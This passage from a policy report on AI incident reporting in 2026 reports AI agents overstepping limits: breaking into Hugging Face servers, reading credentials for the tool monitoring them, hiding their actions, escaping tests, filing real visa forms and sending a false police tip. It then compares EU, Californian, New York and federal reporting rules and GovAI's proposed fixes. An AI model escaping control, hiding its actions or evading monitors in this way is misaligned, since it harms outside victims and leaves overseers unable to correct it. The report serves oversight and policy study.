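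OpenAI gave several reasons for not disclosing the episode. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that breach. That is fair, but OpenAI could have published a separate account. The company also said it considered the episode a case of misalignment, in which an AI system departs from what people intended, and much like others it had already disclosed. Even if the cases were alike, outsiders needed to know about the wiki to judge how often they occurred. NASA's managers had also found it reassuring that each new damaged O-ring resembled earlier ones.

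OpenAI's remaining reason was that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing incidents of this kind. That explains some hesitation over what to publish, but not a refusal to answer a direct question. Representative Pat Ryan says he and a colleague, Greg Casar, asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer.

The earlier model of disclosure explains this more simply. Another admission in August would have hurt OpenAI more than usual, and the chance that anyone would look through a nearly inactive German wiki must have seemed small. We don't know whether anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way, but that reasoning would have led a company to act as OpenAI did.

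Accounts also conflict on whether OpenAI discouraged its own staff from looking further. Four people told Reuters that some investigators wanted to examine a wider pattern of agent activity and met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Nolan adds that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and that OpenAI responded by denying that its lawyers had done so. The denials cover only the lawyers, not executives or other managers, and no outsider has had the access needed to settle whether anyone else discouraged staff.

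The European Commission may have learned about the wiki before the public did. On 7 September it confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, which European law may have required, but it would not say when the report arrived.

### Delays in the 2026 cases

Similar incidents at other companies are harder to date. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed break-ins by their models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July and that the misconfigured tests behind it dated as far back as April. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the others to search their logs or made them more willing to admit what they already knew.

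An outsider also found an earlier attempt on Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller discovered in September that agents had taken over two user accounts there and begun testing the site on 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report describes an agent using someone's exposed credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went further. OpenAI then privately told Hugging Face what Wiedermann-Möller had found.

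In the table, the detection delay runs from the start of each event, and the notification delay runs from when the developer discovered it. A dash marks an unconfirmed date or delay.

| Event in 2026 | Developer discovered it | Affected party told | Public told | Detection delay | Notification delay | Stage where the warning was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 0 days to Hugging Face, 1 to the public | 1, noticing |
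| OpenAI agents go online without permission, 26 May | Around 26 May | – | 26 August | About 0 days | 92 days | 4, escalation |
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face, 13 May | – | September | Partly on 26 August, more fully in September | – | – | Probably 1, noticing |
| OpenAI agents use the German wiki, from May | Weeks before 4 September | – | 4 September, by outsiders | – | Weeks | 5, disclosure |
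| Agents try to break into an Australian government health site, May or June | – | – | Later in 2026, by Transluce | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | – | – | 30 July | – | – | Probably 1, noticing |
| Google's model gets into three companies' websites, May | – | – | After The Wall Street Journal asked | – | – | Probably 5, disclosure |

OpenAI was slower than the first row suggests. It told Hugging Face on the day it recognised its own role, but Hugging Face had found the break-in itself and announced it four days earlier. The 92-day delay in the second row is an upper estimate. It falls to 71 days if counted to 5 August, when OpenAI described some of the May activity in a conference talk.

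Even without a discovery date, outsiders can put limits on the total time between an incident and its disclosure. The wiki activity started in May, so the public learned of it between 96 and 126 days later. Anthropic disclosed the earliest tests at least 91 days after they took place. Outsiders need the developers' help to work out how much of each delay came before the developer noticed the incident and how much came after. The split matters because it shows whether a company needs better monitoring or an incentive to disclose what it has already found.

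The late May sighting has the shortest detection delay in the table but the longest confirmed notification delay, because the people who saw the agents were not the ones who decided what to disclose.

A later incident reached the public much faster. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past new limits on internet access. The company had disclosed this by 25 September, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). By then journalists, senators and volunteer researchers were looking for such cases, so this case doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would report an incident if nobody were looking.

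### Cases that have not surfaced

The table includes only incidents that people outside the developer eventually learned of. It leaves out incidents that developers noticed and kept to themselves, and those that nobody has noticed. The true number could be slightly higher than the known number or many times higher.

Recent searches suggest that the true number of cases is much higher. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers who found the wiki posts, told Fortune (2026) that later finds on other sites pointed to activity before and after the period his group had described. DT Next reports that OpenAI's review of past activity found more cases of unauthorised internet access that its systems had missed.

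The missing cases also make delays look shorter than they are. Suppose developers have ten incidents a month from January to September. Five of each month's ten become public after one month, and the other five after ten months. Someone who counts at the end of September will find only the 40 quick cases from January to August and calculate an average delay of one month. The true average is five and a half months, and 50 of the 90 incidents are still hidden. Incidents with long delays enter the count last, so an average taken during 2026 is almost certainly too short.

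For the same reason, the table can't show which stage loses the most warnings. A team that spots a misbehaving agent, stops the test and fixes the cause leaves nothing for a journalist to find. OpenAI's staff may have done this dozens of times in the spring, and the warnings they lost may have been rare exceptions. Only the company's internal records could show whether that happened.

Readers also can't use the table to rank companies. OpenAI's models account for the most known incidents, about a dozen by DT Next's count. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, partly blames poor security and careless training there, though he thinks other developers are not much better. He may be right about OpenAI, but its agents were also unusually easy to identify, because about half the accounts on the wiki had names that suggested a link with the company. Volunteers who have found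 one developer's traces will also naturally look for more from that developer. As with the hospital units that reported the most drug errors, the developer with the most known incidents isn't necessarily the most dangerous, and a developer that never searches its logs will have no incidents to disclose.

A regulator could estimate the number of hidden cases by comparing two lists, as in the capture-recapture method. OpenAI could give the regulator every incident that its own review has found, and the regulator could check how many of them outsiders had discovered independently. The estimate would apply only to agents that left traces on public websites, because outsiders cannot find incidents that stayed inside the company's network. To estimate the number of those internal incidents, an independent investigator would have to search a random sample of the logs.

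## Reporting rules for AI developers, tested against the 2026 cases

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California law already required AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. State officials said the breach did not meet the law's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

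Wei and Heim count only four jurisdictions that required incident reporting specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. China's rule mainly concerns illegal content. New York has since passed its own law, and in October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary practices for American developers.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Once the rules for those systems take effect, a provider will have to tell national authorities about any *serious incident*. Sidhu and colleagues list the qualifying events: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property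 or the environment. The provider will have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest.

Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, so it matters more to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It requires providers of these models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the same deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days, and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks in which the model was involved.

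California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a *critical safety incident*, which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk (one that threatens more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) materialises and does harm.
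- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The developer has 15 days to tell the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

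New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of a reportable incident. It covered "critical harm", meaning harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. It also covered a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence that critical harm had become more likely. The amended Act uses California's definition instead. From January 2027, large developers will have to report within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, but the Act will miss the same events as California's law.

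| Regime | Deadline after discovery | Who receives the report | Near misses | Models in training or internal use | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities | Not covered | Not covered | Nothing by default |
| EU, Article 55 and Code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The AI Office | Not covered | Disputed | Nothing by default |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if there is imminent danger | Only dangerous deception of the developer | Covered | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
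| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | Covered | An annual report by that office |
| US practices of 16 October | None | Affected parties, then federal agencies | Covered | Covered | What other laws require |

### The federal definition of a control incident

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The document uses the Trump administration's current term for AI, "super intelligence".

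The National Law Review sets out the two central definitions. A *control incident*, such as the Hugging Face breach, involves significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise their operator's explicit or implicit limits, or its oversight. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A control incident differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the AI system is the source of the trouble rather than the target of an attack, and it can happen without harming anyone outside the developer. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete applications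 there. Nobody had hacked the model and the department's systems were never compromised, but the model had left the task it was given.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. So if an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies don't treat this as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is useful to researchers because a tricked agent and one that strays on its own need different remedies. It is less useful in the first days after an event, when the developer may not know which kind of agent was involved. A company that waits to find out could lose a week, so it would do better to report the event as a possible control incident and correct the label later.

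The definition also leaves "significant" open to dispute. Google's Gemini model entered three companies' websites during a test. It may have interpreted its instructions as allowing this, but nobody had instructed it to do so. The event probably counts under the October definition, though a company could say that a brief visit was not significant.

The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review's lawyers expect them to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. They also expect the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That would give companies a financial reason to comply, but only gradually.

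### What the White House has demanded since

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Within days it had to respond to Anthropic's disclosures about the visa forms and a model that sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. The Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called this a national security duty. It also warned that it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

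The Force named no penalty and, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, did not say how compliance would be monitored. On 17 October Jay Clayton, the head of the Force, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to send the president its recommendations. Meanwhile, Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing a process for companies to report incidents.

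Until the Force settles on a legal basis, a deadline and a penalty, a company that reports late mainly risks a public rebuke. That may matter to a company that wants government contracts, but a company that expects nobody to find out has little reason to worry about it.

### OpenAI's own framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). It had often waited to combine several cases into one report.

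Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes a process in which any OpenAI employee may now flag a case. Senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it and then put it on one of three tracks.

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | Six business days |
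| Minor investigation | Some technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex cases, including those where outsiders may need to be told | None |

OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the large-investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the framework sets no time limit for the case that did most to prompt it. The victim of a break-in needs to know at once who did it, even if nobody can yet say why. OpenAI could promise a short notice within six business days and explain the incident later, since complex cases take longer to understand and a hurried report can be wrong.

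For simpler cases the targets would be a big improvement. In one of the six reports, a model couldn't find a source to cite, so it uploaded a file to a public site and cited that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this to October 2025, about eleven months before the report. In another, agents that were supposed to use only local files shared some over the public internet in April 2026, five months before the report. OpenAI describes all six as cases it had observed in the previous six months, so it may have taken a long time to notice the October incident, and the new targets wouldn't have shortened that part of the delay.

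The framework gives OpenAI's staff a recognised route for reporting that agents are misbehaving, which they seem to have lacked in May. It also removes one of the company's excuses for staying silent about the German wiki, which was that no standard existed for disclosing such things. But OpenAI still decides what to publish, and nobody outside can tell how many flagged cases it turned down. It could easily fix this by publishing how many cases employees flag, how many it investigates and how many it discloses.

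### How three cases fare

The table applies each regime to the Hugging Face breach, the German wiki and the Philadelphia police tip. Several of these rules came after the events, so their entries show what would happen if the same thing occurred again.

| Regime | Hugging Face breach | German wiki | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU, Article 55 and Code | OpenAI notified the EU; duty disputed | OpenAI notified the EU; duty disputed | Probably not covered |
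| California, SB 53 | Not covered, according to officials | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| US practices of 16 October | Control incident, voluntary report | Probably a control incident, voluntary report | Probably a control incident, voluntary report |
| Super Intelligence Force | Immediate disclosure, no stated penalty | Unclear | Immediate disclosure, no stated penalty |
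| OpenAI's framework | Large investigation, no time limit | Probably the same track | Not applicable, as the model was Anthropic's |

None of the three cases clearly triggers a binding reporting duty with a deadline and a penalty, and the only regime that fairly clearly covers all three is voluntary.

#### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). They also read 956 passwords and other secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that was monitoring them.

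But nobody died or was hurt, which rules out the reporting triggers for stolen weights and for loss of control, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The damage was also far below $1 billion, so the breach didn't count as a catastrophic risk that had materialized.

Deception of the developer is the closest fit. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but the agents were taking a test of hacking skill, so the exemption may not have applied. The deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An official could reasonably think that agents who broke into a company to cheat on a test had not shown such a risk. Someone else could reply that hundreds of agents working together to get past their developer's controls are exactly what legislators were worried about.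 The developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides that the threshold isn't met, the state may never hear of the case.

#### Whether EU duties reach an unreleased model

Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that ran nearly all the agents in the attack. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its provider places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models at that stage. On a literal reading of the Act, OpenAI had no duty to report what the model did.

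There are three arguments on the other side. First, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. If the unreleased model came from the same run as a product already on sale, OpenAI could hardly call it a separate prototype. Second, the remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the European market in July, its smaller part in the attack might have been enough. Third, the exemption for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents were attacking a real company. A lawyer for OpenAI would answer that the agents' escape from a laboratory was not a real-world test.

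The first argument seems the strongest of the three, but it depends on how OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI notified the EU authorities anyway, but a cautious company may report without conceding that it had to, and a less cautious developer might not report at all. An exemption for unreleased models made more sense when a laboratory test could harm only the laboratory. In 2026, agents reached other people's computers during tests, and whether the model had been released makes no difference to the owners of those computers.

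#### What deadlines do for the police tip

According to Hoefer, the model in the Philadelphia case sent the false tip in July, Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model sent the tip on 15 July, and Anthropic found it on 25 September and told the police on 5 October. The detection delay would be 72 days and the notification delay 10. A law requiring notification within 72 hours would cut the total from 82 days to 75. Every deadline in these laws starts when the developer discovers the incident, so none of them would shorten the 72-day detection delay.

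To shorten the first part, a regulator could require developers to search their agents' logs at set intervals, or start the reporting period when a competent developer should have noticed the incident. The Commission's template for incident reports at least makes the delay visible, because it includes the dates on which an incident started, ended and was detected. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the template doesn't define these dates. An "end date" could be when the developer fixed the system or when the harm stopped.

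### If the earlier warnings had counted

Testing these rules against the breach is too generous, because a warning at that point was too late. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission. Reports about those agents would have been useful, but no law required them.

A bill before Congress might have required OpenAI to report the sighting of 26 May. Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of designated models to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts to evade human oversight among the reportable events. If the sighting had qualified as reportable, OpenAI's report would have been due on 2 June, 39 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

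Those 39 days would have helped only if someone at the department had understood the report and pressed OpenAI to close the gap. The FAA, for example, had years of data about helicopters near Washington and didn't use it. But even if the department had done nothing, OpenAI would have had to write down what its staff knew in one place and have a manager sign it. The leaders of incident response might then have learned about the message board before July.

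Research on data breaches also suggests that the details of a reporting threshold matter. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that make companies report breaches. Where companies had to report to the state attorney general, consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data. Companies there read the exemption literally and didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key, a case the exemption was never meant to cover. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches. However, complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, and the states that tightened their laws may have differed in other ways.

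### Seven choices in designing a scheme

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting scheme by seven design choices. California's law and the October practices are near opposites on several of them.

| Choice | Options | SB 53 | Practices of 16 October |
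|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Mostly accountability | Mostly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or others; agencies or private bodies | Developers and the public, to the state | Developers and testers, to victims and federal agencies |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security | Loss of control |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, dangerous situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm | Near miss or harm |
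| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Known to the state | Known to the agencies |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Annual summary, possible action | Sharing of lessons |

Wei and Heim found few schemes that pursued both learning and accountability, because the two goals favor opposite choices in the rest of a scheme's design. They suggest that a government with both aims may need more than one scheme, as aviation has.

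For AI, this would mean requiring developers to report a short list of serious events to a regulator, and setting up a broader channel for near misses, run by a body that can't punish anyone. The agencies behind the October practices could run the near-miss channel. NIST is not a regulator, so it has some of the advantage that NASA had over the FAA. Developers may be warier of sending reports to the NSA, an intelligence agency.

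Wei and Heim also want reports from more kinds of people. Pesticide incidents reach the authorities through farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, because each sees a different part of the harm. Website owners, cloud companies and test contractors similarly see different parts of the harm from AI agents. Only a few of the 2026 incidents came to light because the developer noticed first.

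### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI makes seven recommendations for American states and the EU. Each has at least one case from 2026 behind it.

| Recommendation | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI had no duty to report the agents it saw going online in May |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | It is unclear whether EU duties applied to the unreleased model |
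| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Nobody has established whose agents attacked a US Education Department site |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Investigators had to ask OpenAI for missing data |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI kept the German wiki quiet for weeks |
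| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI resumed cyber tests two days after agents had taken over its repository |

The first two would change the coverage table most, since together they would bring all three cases within the law. Both are needed because most of the near misses seen in 2026 occurred in internal tests, and a rule that covered those tests only after harm occurred would have missed the sighting in May.

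The last recommendation is the one that industries with long experience of reporting struggled with most. United's notice about the Dulles approach was correct, but it never reached TWA's pilots. GovAI notes that the EU receives reports but doesn't require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### What data to keep

An investigator can reconstruct what an agent did only if the developer has kept the evidence. The October practices contain the most detailed list so far of what to keep. They recommend that developers keep time-stamped, tamper-evident logs of the agent's actions, tool use and written reasoning. Developers should also keep, to the extent an investigation needs them, the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, copies of the test environment and records of blocked actions.

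Records of blocked actions are worth keeping because they show near misses. If an agent tried a forbidden action forty times and was blocked each time, an investigator can learn a lot from those attempts. Intermediate versions of the model are worth keeping because a behavior can appear partway through training, and nobody can find out when it appeared without them.

Such records can contain private or secret material. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw a conflict between keeping users' prompts for investigators and protecting their contents. NIST plans new guidance on logs but has set no deadline for it. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from such data. The conflict is milder for tests inside a company, since most of the prompts are the company's own. A legislator could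 therefore start with training and testing logs and leave customers' conversations until later.

A rule also needs to set a minimum period for keeping logs. Anthropic took about two months to find the police tip, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have found it.

### Adding up small events

Some events look too small to report individually. According to a State Department official, Anthropic's model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. Together, the 20 incomplete forms suggest that something is wrong with how the model treats the boundary between a test and the real world. In one of the cases it published in September, OpenAI likewise found 27 instances in which a model had edited the summaries it used to continue its own work.

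Gomez and colleagues' escalation criteria are meant for such cases. They combine the harm from incidents that share a root cause. A simpler rule could require developers to report any five similar uninstructed actions within 30 days. Under that rule, the visa forms would have qualified for reporting in August.

The rule has two weaknesses. Anthropic discovered the forms only in late September, so it would have reported them then, not in August. A developer could also describe five events differently enough that no two seem alike. The underlying problem, which Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved, is that nobody has agreed when a repeated failure is one incident and when it is many.

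### Objections to wider reporting

Critics worry that near-miss reports would overwhelm regulators, which is reasonable given how little time the road-safety regulator had for each complaint. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents had caused no harm and fewer than 1% had caused major harm, so a scheme that adds near misses will probably receive far more reports.

But there are few frontier developers. Suppose six of them each report 10 control incidents and 1,000 near misses a year. If an analyst spends 40 hours on each incident and half an hour on each near miss, the work takes 2,400 + 3,000 = 5,400 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs. It would take far longer if companies forwarded every alert from their automatic monitors, because there could be millions of them. The rules should therefore require companies to have a person confirm that each near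 miss happened, then send near misses in batches with a common format. Companies should have to report serious incidents separately and immediately.

Hoefer raises a harder objection, that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. Unlike a person, an American company can't refuse to hand over records on the ground of self-incrimination, so any protection has to come from legislation. The National Law Review's lawyers already advise developers to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That is sensible advice to a client, but it tends to produce the thin reports that cybersecurity investigators have described.

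GovAI proposes a safe harbour like the one the FAA offers airlines. A good one would stop regulators from fining a developer over what it reports promptly, and would stop the report from being used as evidence in lawsuits. Victims could still sue using other evidence, and a company that reports only after a journalist has contacted it would get no protection. Clayton's position makes this harder, because he wants companies to be candid with the government but has also told them that if their product hacks a website, "you are responsible". The two can be compatible, but until the Force explains how, a company's lawyers will pay more attention to the warning about responsibility.

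Some details are also dangerous to publish. A full account of how agents escaped from a test would help anyone who wanted to repeat it, and may reveal a flaw that other companies haven't yet fixed. Wei and Heim distinguish security flaws, where sharing carries risks, from safety hazards, where sharing is essential to learning. Control incidents often involve both. The usual solution is to disclose in stages. The developer first tells the victim and the maker of the faulty software, then the regulator, and publishes the technical details once a fix is available. California's law already exempts incident reports from public records requests. The risks of publication are a reason to omit or delay details in a public report, but not to keep the incident from the regulator. If nobody sets a date for publication, reports can stay private, as happened with the FDA's collection of device reports.

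Finally, the state laws cover only some of the organisations that run powerful agents. California's reporting duty applies to those who train the largest models, and New York's applies only to the large developers among them. Supporters of these limits want to spare small companies the paperwork, but small companies can rent a model capable of the Hugging Face attack, even though most could not train one. Neither Trajectory Labs nor the security firm Irregular is known for training frontier models, yet Trajectory Labs was running the agents that probed Epoch AI's website, and Irregular was running the test in which Gemini entered three companies' sites.

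The October practices avoid the problem by addressing anyone who trains or tests highly capable agents with little supervision. A law could do the same but require less of small operators, for example only a one-page notice to the developer and to anyone affected. The developer would then send the notice to the regulator, along with any relevant records from its own logs. Without a duty like this, a developer could also move its riskiest tests to a contractor and have less to report.
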